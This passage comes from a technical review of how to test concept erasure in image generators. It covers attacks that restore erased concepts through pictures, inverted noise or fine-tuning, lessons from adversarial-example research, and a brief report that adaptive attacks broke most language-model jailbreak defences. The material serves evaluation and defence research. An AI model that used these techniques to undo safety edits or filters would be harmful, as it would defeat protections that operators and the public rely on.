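| Van Gogh's style | 59.60 | 37.20 | 97.20 | 97.40 |
| Church | 26.40 | 34.60 | 62.40 | 73.40 |
| Parachute | 19.00 | 69.20 | 59.80 | 97.00 |

RECALL was also faster, taking about 64 seconds per attack on the nudity task, compared with 232 for UnlearnDiffAtk. On two other sets of nudity prompts, its success rate averaged 88.20% and 65.44%. Its advantage over text attacks was large for parachutes but negligible for Van Gogh's style, where the token search already worked nearly every time.

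For parachutes, the unmodified reference picture and the prompt had a 69.20% success rate without any search, so part of RECALL's success may come from the picture itself. Liu and colleagues reply that RECALL's outputs are about as varied as those from text prompts, and take this as evidence that it recovers the concept rather than simply reworking the picture.

Liu and colleagues report that all earlier attacks had limited success against AdvUnlearn and RECE. Xiang and colleagues' token-search results for AdvUnlearn fit this finding, but their Concept Inversion result for nudity does not. The two papers disagree about RECE, since Xiang's group reached success rates above 60% with two token searches on both nudity and Van Gogh's style. Differences in the copies of RECE or in the attack settings could explain the disagreement. One group's tests are not enough to treat RECE as robust to text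 attacks.

REFORGE, an attack by Zou and colleagues, works without the erased model's weights. The attacker can only send that model a picture and a prompt and look at the result, up to ten times. All optimisation runs on a stand-in, a publicly available Stable Diffusion model. The attacker first reduces a reference picture to broad strokes in six colours, which keeps the layout and removes the detail. The attacker then uses the stand-in's cross-attention layers to find which parts of this sketch belong to the concept, and concentrates gradient steps on those parts to bring the sketch's latent closer to that of the reference picture. This takes about 35 seconds, while the black-box text attacks in the comparison take 290 to 1,000 seconds.

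Of the hardened methods, Zou and colleagues tested only AdvUnlearn.

| Success rate on AdvUnlearn (%) | Prompt alone | Best of three text attacks | REFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (150 cases) | 4.66 | 2.33 | 62.66 |
| Parachute (45 cases) | 4.44 | 6.66 | 57.77 |
| Van Gogh's style (48 cases) | 14.58 | 12.50 | 20.83 |

The first two rows show a method that resists black-box text attacks but fails when the user can also supply an image. The third row does not show this pattern, because its 20.83% is ten images out of 48 cases, compared with seven for the prompt alone.

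REFORGE also failed against some methods without adversarial training. Against MACE, which erases many concepts at once, it brought back nudity in 14.66% of cases, compared with 24.00% for the unmodified prompts. The main comparison doesn't test the reference picture or the stroke sketch before optimisation, so it doesn't show how much the optimisation contributed. RECALL and REFORGE are not fully independent evidence, because Renyang Liu is the first author of one paper and the corresponding author of the other.

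### An attack without text

TINA, the attack that gives the paper by Xiang and colleagues its name, tries to take the prompt out of the experiment altogether. Like the latent test in M-ErasureBench, it looks for starting noise from which the erased model will produce a given picture under an empty prompt. Its new part is a more exact inversion. At each step, the correct latent $z_t$ has to satisfy

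$$z_t=C_1(t)\,z_{t-1}+C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are known numbers from the noise schedule and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. Standard inversion avoids the problem by feeding the network the previous latent, $z_{t-1}$, and accepts a small error. Over 50 steps these errors add up, and the final picture loses the details that define the concept. TINA uses the standard estimate as a first guess, then takes 25 gradient steps to reduce the difference between the two sides before it moves on.

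Xiang and colleagues tested twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on the concepts it was designed to erase. The target pictures came from the original model. For nudity, the attack succeeded in 71% to 98% of cases across eight methods, including 80.28% for RECE, 78.87% for AdvUnlearn and 80.99% for STEREO. For the tench, it succeeded in 68% to 78% of cases across five methods, including 72% for STEREO.

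For Van Gogh's style, TINA's success rates were 74% against RECE and 70% against AdvUnlearn, but only 44% against STEREO. In the failed cases, the painting's layout came back without the brushwork and colours. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's training may have disturbed the model's visual representation of the style as well as its link to text. Their results contradict their claim that TINA had the highest success rate against every defence. On Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk did better against Ablating Concepts (77% to 74%) and against SPM, a method that adds a small adapter to the model (88% to 80%).

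TINA needs the extra optimisation. On an ESD model with the tench erased, standard inversion with the concept's name succeeded in 30% of cases, TINA with too few gradient steps in 46%, and the full version in 70%. TINA also recovered parachutes from an ESD-treated PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. This suggests that the vulnerability may not be specific to U-Nets, although the evidence is only a set of sample pictures.

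Xiang and colleagues conclude that current methods "merely obscure" the visual knowledge. As evidence, they fed the recovered starting noise for four erased objects into ESD models. The noise showed little grouping by object, but the network's internal activations formed separate clusters for tenches, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks. These clusters show that the network processes the four kinds of noise differently, but they are weaker evidence that the knowledge survived in the weights without the same test on a model that never learned these objects.

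TINA is also of little use for making new pictures, because it needs a picture of the concept and returns a close copy of it. Its results are more relevant to the claim that a concept has been removed from the model than to the everyday risk of misuse.

### What defenders can answer

Many of the highest attack success rates require the model's weights, and Weng and colleagues call such white-box access rarely realistic. A hosted service that accepts learned vectors would have done well with Receler, which let through only 12.4% of transferred vectors. But attacks that use pictures or latents can also work without the weights. Transferred latents revived the concept in 79.0% of images from Receler, and REFORGE defeated AdvUnlearn on two of three tasks with ten queries and no weights. A service that accepts only text is safer, at least against the attacks these groups tried.

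Another defense improves the search for adversarial vectors during training. S-GRACE, by Yin and colleagues, keeps RACE's single sample but adds a penalty when the adversarial vector drifts from the concept's meaning, as the original CLIP text encoder represents it. In their test on partly erased models, the penalty raised the average CLIP score from 23.79 to 24.73, close to the 24.97 from AdvUnlearn's more compute-intensive search. For the concept "church" alone, the gain was only 0.13.

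The erasure step retrains the text encoder to move the encoding of each adversarial vector away from the concept's original encoding. The retraining is also meant to keep the new encoding fairly close to the vector's old one, so that the concept maps to something related, and to preserve the encodings of a list of similar harmless prompts. The whole procedure takes four minutes per concept, and Yin and colleagues claim that it achieves state-of-the-art robustness.

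S-GRACE changes only the text encoder, which limits what that claim can cover. An attack that starts from inverted noise with an empty prompt would use the original denoising network, and the edit could affect it only by changing how the encoder represents the empty prompt. Someone who has downloaded the model could also put the original text encoder back.

Weng and colleagues propose IRECE to counter inverted latents during generation. At an early denoising step, it uses cross-attention maps to find the image region associated with the erased concept and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. With white-box latents and an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the share of images showing the concept from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler.

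These reductions are substantial, but the testers computed the latents without accounting for the extra step, and an attacker who knew about it could search for noise that still works despite it. As with Safe Latent Diffusion, a user who runs the model locally can also delete IRECE's extra step. In its main description, IRECE takes the attention maps from the original, unerased model, so the operator would have to run that model alongside the erased one.

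## What research on adversarial examples learned about testing defences

Several years before anyone erased a concept from an image generator, researchers who protect image classifiers went through a similar cycle of claims and breaks. Their problem was the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person sees no difference. In the usual setting, the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, often 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, and looks for the change that does the most harm:

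$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the correct label, $f$ the classifier and $L$ its loss, which is large when the classifier is wrong. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$, and repeats.

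Researchers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Higher robust accuracy is better for the defender, unlike a higher attack success rate. The figure is only an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

One defence, adversarial training, has held up fairly well. It uses PGD to alter images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The hardened erasure methods, such as RACE and AdvUnlearn, apply the same idea to image generators.

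### Ten detectors

Most early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six did much worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. Against attacks designed with full knowledge of each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

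Carlini and Wagner's attacks on two similar detectors show that an attacker may need to alter images only slightly more to evade detection. Grosse and colleagues had retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for adversarial examples. It recognised 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner made for the unprotected classifier. When they ran the same attack on the retrained classifier itself, the attack succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average.

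Gong and colleagues had trained a separate network as the detector, and it caught 98%. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one function with an extra class:

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

$Z_F$ holds the classifier's scores for the $N$ ordinary classes, and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, which is positive for a suspicious input. The extra class gets the highest score only when $Z_D$ is positive, so an input that $G$ assigns to a wrong ordinary class has fooled both networks. The attack again succeeded every time.

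The attack uses a single constant to weigh keeping the alteration small against producing a wrong label. No constant works well if the loss $G$ varies by several orders of magnitude, so Carlini and Wagner kept $G$ mostly linear. They found that the most obvious loss function often made a defence look much more robust than it was.

### Defences that hide the gradient

By 2018, developers commonly tested their defences with strong gradient-based attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they kept an attack from finding a useful gradient although adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues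 broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, and therefore the classifier's output too. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow. Raising the pixel to 0.71 flips one digit, and enough flips across the image can change the label. The gradient doesn't reflect this because it describes only the effect of very small changes.

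Ordinary gradient descent does not work against thermometer encoding, so its developers built their own attack for the encoded inputs. They trained the classifier against this attack and reported 80% robust accuracy at $\epsilon=0.031$. However, adversarial examples made on another model reduced the classifier's accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access to a model can do everything that an attacker without it can, so the developers' white-box attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much. Its failure to do so suggested a fault in the attack.

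Athalye and colleagues used a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the output, and a backward pass, which works out how each part of the network affected it. BPDA keeps the real defence in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For a thermometer with $l$ levels, digit $k$ is 1 if the pixel value $x$ exceeds $k/l$ and 0 otherwise. The substitute is

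$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

which increases gradually once $x$ passes $k/l$. (The paper recovers the digits from $\hat\tau$ by rounding down, but this would make nearly all of them zero. Rounding up gives the encoding it describes.) Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. For a defence that cleans up an image and returns something close to the original, the approximation can simply be the identity function, as if the cleaning step were not there.

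BPDA reduced the thermometer model's robust accuracy from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so the encoding made the classifier less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the comparatively weak attack used to train the model.

Some defences hide the gradient with randomness. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so an alteration that worked for one random draw could fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for an alteration that works on average across the draws. At each step, it averages the gradient over several random transformations $t_i$:

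$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_t\,f(t(x))=\mathbb E_t\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce it to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

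Gradients can also vanish or explode in a very long computation. This happens in PixelDefend, which passes each image through a slow generative model to remove alterations before classification. BPDA bypassed the long computation and reduced accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
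- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
- A larger $\epsilon$ does not help the attacker.
- An attack with no limit on the alteration fails to reach 100% success.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" says that the signs it lists of a hidden gradient may not reveal every case. It could not refute the claims for two of the defences it tested, both of which used adversarial training and did not hide the gradient.

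### The advice of 2019

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned this experience into advice for anyone who tests a defence. One of their reasons for testing with an attacker is that random tests rarely find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly. Their main recommendations are these:

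- State a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it. Anyone who claims to have broken the defence must stay within the same threat model.
- Design adaptive attacks against the complete defence. Success against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even then, and they came to regret not having made this clear.
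- Use attacks that differ in kind, including at least one that needs no gradient. Don't rely on the attack that the developers used in training.
- Give each attack enough steps, and check that doubling the number does not raise its success rate. Few realistic attackers can afford 100 steps but not 1,000.
- Try any new attack on an undefended model or on a defence that others have already broken. If it fails there too, the attack is at fault.
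- Report accuracy without an attack as well as all attack settings, and release the code and the trained model. Athalye's group spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as evaluating them.
- Combine the results of several attacks image by image.

The last recommendation is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the test images and another attack fools it on the other half. Each leaves 50% accuracy, and a table of averages will show 50% as the worst result. A real attacker can try both attacks on every image and will always succeed. If $f(a(x))$ is 1 when the classifier withstands attack $a$ on image $x$ and 0 otherwise, the tester should report the left-hand side:

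$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a}\,f(a(x))\;\le\;\min_{a}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,f(a(x))$$

Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and ask readers not to follow it mechanically. A defence could satisfy every item and still be useless, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

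Almost no developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested the robustness of thirteen of these better-tested defences. They chose defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and published all thirteen results. Every defence was weaker than its developers had claimed, and most gave no more protection than an ordinary model. Twelve of the thirteen development teams confirmed the findings.

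Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with existing techniques. They found that developers often tested their own defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it. Earlier papers on broken defences may have encouraged this by leaving out their failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues therefore describe their whole process and draw seven themes from it, numbered T0 to T6.

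- T0: keep the attack simple. One detector's developers had tested it with a loss made of four terms, which is hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial example and moved it back towards the original image until the detector accepted it. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, with no detections.
- T1: attack the full defence, or a function close to it. One defence ended with the operation $\log(\exp(y))$. Mathematically, this returns $y$ unchanged, but on a computer it makes the gradients unstable. The defence failed once Tramèr and colleagues removed the operation.
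- T2: find the parts that matter and target them. A defence based on generative models used three networks, four score terms and a detector. Tramèr and colleagues started from the hypothesis that attacking a single score term might be enough.
- T3: change the objective if that makes the attack easier. One detector looked for inputs that were unusually sensitive to noise or that the classifier labelled with unusual confidence, and its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until the classifier's scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Detection fell to 17% or less, and to 0% when they added EOT.
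- T4: use a consistent loss, meaning one where a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. One defence had a separate detector for each class and chose the class with the highest score. Its developers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising every score equally, which changes nothing. A better loss reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.
- T5: try different ways of optimising the loss. A search that only queries the model can succeed where its gradient is misleading.
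- T6: use a strong attack in adversarial training. ME-Net, which randomly masks an image and reconstructs it, had 32% robust accuracy when its developers combined it with adversarial training. The same network has over 40% with adversarial training alone.

Tramèr and colleagues did not reduce every defence's accuracy to zero, so they had to decide when to stop. For the defence with one detector per class, they say both the defence and their attack were simple and nothing suggested a hidden gradient. Doubling the steps to 200 and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, which they accept is evidence but not proof.

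### From hypothesis to attack on k-Winners-Take-All

The defence k-Winners-Take-All shows this process from start to finish. Neural networks apply a simple function, the activation, to the output of each layer. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual activation with one that keeps the $k$ largest numbers in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } \mathbf y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

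The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps a tenth of the numbers. A tiny change to the image can alter which ones it keeps, which makes the output jump. The developers intended this to make the gradient useless. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$, they claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% with adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues began by reading the paper on the defence. The developers had used gradient-based attacks with only 20 to 40 steps and no repeats. They had also tested the defence on adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network, and described this as the strongest black-box attack. Such examples often fail because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside. Tramèr and colleagues were most suspicious because the developers had tried no attack that queries the defended network directly.

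Next, they ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the search seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot of the loss around unaltered images showed that, within a 0.1% change to the input, the loss repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level. The gradient describes the slope between jumps and contains no information about the jumps themselves, so it could not reliably guide the search.

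This led to the hypothesis that an attack should measure how the loss changes over a wider area, using the loss values themselves. The usual estimate of this kind adds a random perturbation $\delta_j$ to the image, subtracts the same perturbation, and compares the two losses:

$$g(x)\approx\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\,\big[L(f(x+\delta_j),y)-L(f(x-\delta_j),y)\big]$$

The estimated gradient points more towards perturbations that raise the loss. Tramèr and colleagues used $M=20{,}000$ perturbed images per step, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8/255, the same size as the permitted alteration. After 100 steps, the attack had reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The formula printed in their paper instead averages the network's own gradients. This does not fit their description of a black-box attack, and it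 would still miss the jumps between plateaus.

The k-Winners-Take-All activation cancelled most of the benefit of adversarial training, which on its own would have given far more than 0.16% accuracy under attack. This happened because the network was trained against attacks that could not expose its weaknesses.

### AutoAttack and the dispute over automation

Hand-built attacks take skill and time, and their results depend on who builds them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observe that even developers who try to follow the 2019 advice can get misleading results. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks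 for the smallest change to the image that alters its label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradient.

The two versions of PGD use different losses because the gradient of the common choice, cross-entropy, shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident and may round to zero. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant can therefore make it look robust without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the constant cancels out. On one model, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the attack with the new loss.

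Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. In 48 cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 of those cases and more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case, it came within 0.03 points of the reported figure. They propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and do not call it the ultimate attack.

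Tramèr and colleagues reply that no automated tool can evaluate a defence comprehensively, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They note that AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and had only partially broken two that they broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many of the others, such as detectors.

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, which is enough to refute the claim. The hand-built attack reduced it to 0.16%, though on a somewhat different setup. Within AutoAttack, the black-box Square Attack left accuracy at 20.44%, while the two white-box versions of PGD left it at 39.99% and 32.34%. A black-box attack should not beat white-box ones, so a tester who noticed this would have had good reason to build a better attack.

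Later work has tried to make evaluation depend less on individual skill. In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) object that the 2019 checklist rests mainly on human experience. They divide the gap between measured and true robustness into three errors, which occur when the tester permits too few kinds of alteration, optimises a loss that does not match the real goal, or uses a search that fails to find the best alteration. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of attacks in the ensemble. It uses RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, which lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. Both figures are needed because AutoAttack does not always find the worst case. AutoAttack is good at exposing weak defences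 quickly, but a model that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

The same pattern appeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied twelve defences against prompts that make a model misbehave. The original papers had mostly tested these defences with fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose searches that used little computing power, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used more computing power for the search, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences. Human attackers often did better than automated methods, which is further evidence against relying on a fixed collection of attacks.

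### What does not carry over to image generators

Tests of classifiers depend on the limit $\epsilon$, which has no natural equivalent for prompts. A user can type anything, so a string of nonsense tokens that produces a church counts against an erasure even if it doesn't resemble the word "church". An attacker with no limit can always fool a classifier by replacing the image with one from another class, so an unlimited attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time must be faulty. Erased models don't allow this check, because when an unlimited search fails, the search may be faulty or the concept may really be gone. The failed attacks on Forget-Me-Not could be explained either way.

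The limit also guarantees that the altered image still shows the same thing, so a changed label is the classifier's error. But an attack on an image generator can supply part of the concept itself, through a learned vector or a reference picture, such as the unmodified parachute pictures in the RECALL tests.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack on an image generator has succeeded. A tester can compare a classifier's label with the known answer, but a generator's picture has to be judged by a detector that makes its own errors. The picture also depends on random starting noise, so the same prompt may produce a church with one seed and not with another. Tramèr and colleagues found a small version of this problem in the defence based on generative models, which mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time because of its own randomness. An attacker could submit the same image until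 the classifier made a mistake. A success rate for an image generator therefore means little without the number of attempts.

Finally, the two fields make different claims. A typical claim for a classifier is that it keeps 90% accuracy at $\epsilon=0.031$ against an attacker with full access. This concerns only its answers to a defined set of inputs, and attackers do not change the weights, since that would defeat any defence. The claim that a concept has been erased from a generator concerns what the weights contain. If a model resists every prompt, vector and picture in a test, that shows only that those inputs do not bring the concept back. The model could still relearn the concept from a few examples much faster than a model that never knew it.

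## First step: stating what was removed and against which attacker

A developer who reports that "church" has been erased from an image generator may mean that prompts containing the word no longer produce churches, or that the network retains nothing it could use to draw one. A few hundred prompts can support the first claim, but no finite set of tests can prove the second. Testers should settle the wording of the claim before choosing attacks, because the wording determines which results would refute it.

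The concept also needs a boundary. Erasing "church" might or might not be meant to cover chapels, mosques or a bell tower on the horizon. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* raises the question of whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and vice versa. The paper gives no answer and describes the expectations as unclear even for an ideal method. A written rule with a few borderline examples, fixed before testing, at least prevents later arguments about whether such cases count.

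### Five claims of increasing strength

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, write the usual goal of an erasure as a condition on prompts:

$$p_\theta(x\in\mathcal X_{\text{target}}\mid c)=0\quad\text{for all } c\in\mathcal C_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\mathcal X_{\text{target}}$ is the set of images that show the concept, and $\mathcal C_{\text{target}}$ is the set of prompts that the erasure is meant to cover. In practice a tester can only show that the probability is low, not zero. The first four claims in the table below differ only in how large a set of inputs replaces $\mathcal C_{\text{target}}$. The last claim is about the weights $\theta$.

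| Claim | What would refute it | Who could do this |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's name no longer works | "A photo of a church" produces churches | Anyone who can type a prompt |
| No readable prompt works | A paraphrase or description produces churches | Anyone who can type a prompt |
| No text embedding works | A string of nonsense tokens or a learned word vector produces churches | For tokens, anyone who can paste text; for vectors, someone with the weights or a user of a service that accepts vectors |
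| No input of any kind works | A supplied picture or chosen starting noise produces churches | For pictures, users of any service that accepts them; for starting noise, usually someone with the weights |
| The knowledge is no longer in the weights | The model relearns churches much faster than a model that never knew them, or recovers them while training on other things | Someone with the weights, or a user of a service that offers fine-tuning |

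Finding an attack and using it can take different kinds of access. Someone who has downloaded an erased model can search for a token string that makes it generate the erased concept, and a user of a hosted copy can then paste that string into a text box.

Refuting one claim in the table also refutes every stronger claim below it, but passing a test of one claim doesn't establish the stronger ones. Few adversarial prompts succeeded against Receler, yet the erased class came back in nearly every image when Weng and colleagues supplied inverted starting noise. The claim near the bottom of the table covers inputs of any kind, which can include pictures that already contain the concept, such as the unmodified parachute pictures in the RECALL tests. Either the claim has to exclude such inputs, or the test needs a control that shows how much the input contributes.

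The negative prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion can't support the claim about the weights at all, since neither changes them.

### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* examines the gap between the claims about inputs and the claim about the weights. Given the prompt "image of a dog", a model with "dog" erased usually returns a coherent picture of something else. Developers take this as success, but the paper argues that the picture alone isn't enough to tell whether the model has lost its knowledge of dogs or has only stopped connecting the word to that knowledge, since a diffusion model returns a coherent picture even for a random string of letters.

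The paper proposes two mechanisms, which differ in what happens to the model's knowledge of the concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the knowledge remains, and an unusual input can still reach it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely but doesn't change how the prompt steers the model. If the erased concept is dogs, for example, a prompt for a dog still steers the model towards where dog images used to be, and the model draws the nearest thing it still can.

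Removal should produce much the same substitute each time, while avoidance should produce varied pictures. The paper tested this prediction by tracking the images as the erasure grew stronger. Two methods produced a consistent substitute: gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict noise badly for the concept, and Task Vector, which fine-tunes a model towards the concept and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Both variants of ESD gave more varied pictures. Gradient ascent and Task Vector also resisted searches for adversarial inputs better than ESD did, but did more damage to unrelated concepts.

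The distinction is less tidy when applied to real methods, and the paper itself calls it "not absolute". Task Vector withstood a search for word vectors but could still fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably. Although STEREO withstood text attacks, it could finish a picture of the concept that the original model had begun. The paper also acknowledges that the kind of substitute is not decisive. UCE, for instance, redirects a name to a target the developer chooses, which can produce a consistent substitute without removing anything.

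A tester also cannot infer the mechanism from a method's training objective. ESD starts from a formula that lowers the probability of images showing the concept, which sounds like removal, yet its behaviour in these tests looks like avoidance. The classification therefore depends on how each model responds to probes. Calling a method "removal" because it survived some probes, then citing that label as a reason to expect it to survive others, would be circular. The labels work better as hypotheses that a tester can use to choose the next probe.

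### The threat model, item by item

Pham and colleagues make five assumptions about their attacker that are a good starting template for a threat model. The right-hand column of this table adds the details a new test would need.

| Item | Their assumption | What a tester should specify |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights and components of the erased model | Weights or outputs only, and which input channels |
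| Knowledge | The erasure method | Whether this includes its settings, code and list of preserved concepts |
| Examples | Pictures of the concept, for instance from an image search | How many, and whether the attacker also has the original model |
| Computing power | "Moderately significant" | Steps, queries, seeds and hours |
| Changes to the weights | None | Whether fine-tuning is allowed, for how long and on what data |

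Whether the attacker has the original model usually gets too little thought. Some attacks, such as Prompting4Debugging, use the original as a guide, but anyone who has it can already generate the erased concept, such as a church, without an attack. Because anyone could download Stable Diffusion 1.4, an attack on it that needs the original is a good test of the erasure method but a poor measure of practical danger. The danger is greater when a developer releases only the erased weights, and the attacker would then have to work without the original.

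In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) further distinguish attackers by the data they have. The stronger attacker has obtained the exact pictures that the developer used to preserve the model's other abilities, while the weaker one has only similar pictures. The researchers ran their attack under both assumptions, so readers can see how much the leaked data helped.

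The list of five omits the attacker's goal and timing. A single recognisable image of a church may be enough to refute a claim that churches were removed, while a forger needs to produce a painter's style on demand, in new scenes. Timing matters because an attacker may act before the erasure as well as after it.

### Whether the attacker may change the weights

The most contested of the five assumptions is that the weights stay fixed. If a model draws churches after someone has trained it on churches, it may only have learned them from that training. Pham and colleagues tested a similar objection to their word-vector search by training two models on handwritten digits, one of them with a digit left out. The search worked much worse for the missing digit.

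People who download models often fine-tune them for reasons unrelated to the erased concept. A developer who claims that a concept is permanently gone can't reasonably exclude fine-tuning. It is more useful to ask what kind of fine-tuning gives informative results.

Liu and Zhang tried two short attacks on ESD and UCE models, each with one of the ten Imagenette classes erased. The first ran 500 steps of DreamBooth, a popular way to teach a model a particular subject from a few pictures. The second, which they call ESD-Attack, reverses ESD's training objective so that about 200 steps strengthen the model's response to the concept's name. Each cell gives the percentage of images that a ResNet-50 classifier assigned to the erased class.

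| | Original | ESD | ESD after ESD-Attack | ESD after DreamBooth | UCE | UCE after ESD-Attack | UCE after DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 77.00 | 4.75 | 74.50 | 40.50 | 25.00 | 76.00 | 78.50 |
| Parachute | 93.00 | 0.00 | 89.75 | 80.00 | 0.85 | 50.75 | 80.00 |
| French horn | 99.75 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 76.50 | 2.50 | 99.25 | 81.00 |
| Average of ten classes | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

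The paper's text gives 59.03% for ESD-Attack on UCE, but the ten classes in its table average 48.80%. Restoring the cassette player took under seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. The results were not uniform. DreamBooth lowered the figure for golf balls in the UCE model from 68.5% to 15%.

These experiments show that restoring a concept takes little effort, but they are weaker evidence that the concept was still in the model. DreamBooth trains on pictures of the concept, and the paper reports no comparison with a model that never learned it. For ESD-Attack, it is unclear which model supplied the training target. The paper's formula computes the target with the weights $\theta$, but the paper writes the erased weights as $\theta'$, and its text refers to signals within the erased model. If the target came from the original model, the attack would have copied the concept back into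 the erased model.

Fine-tuning on pictures that leave the concept out avoids much of this problem. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned each model on other things of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on a random set of other celebrities. They chose the data to imitate an ordinary update, not to attack the model. The table shows how often (%) a detector found the erased concepts before and after this fine-tuning.

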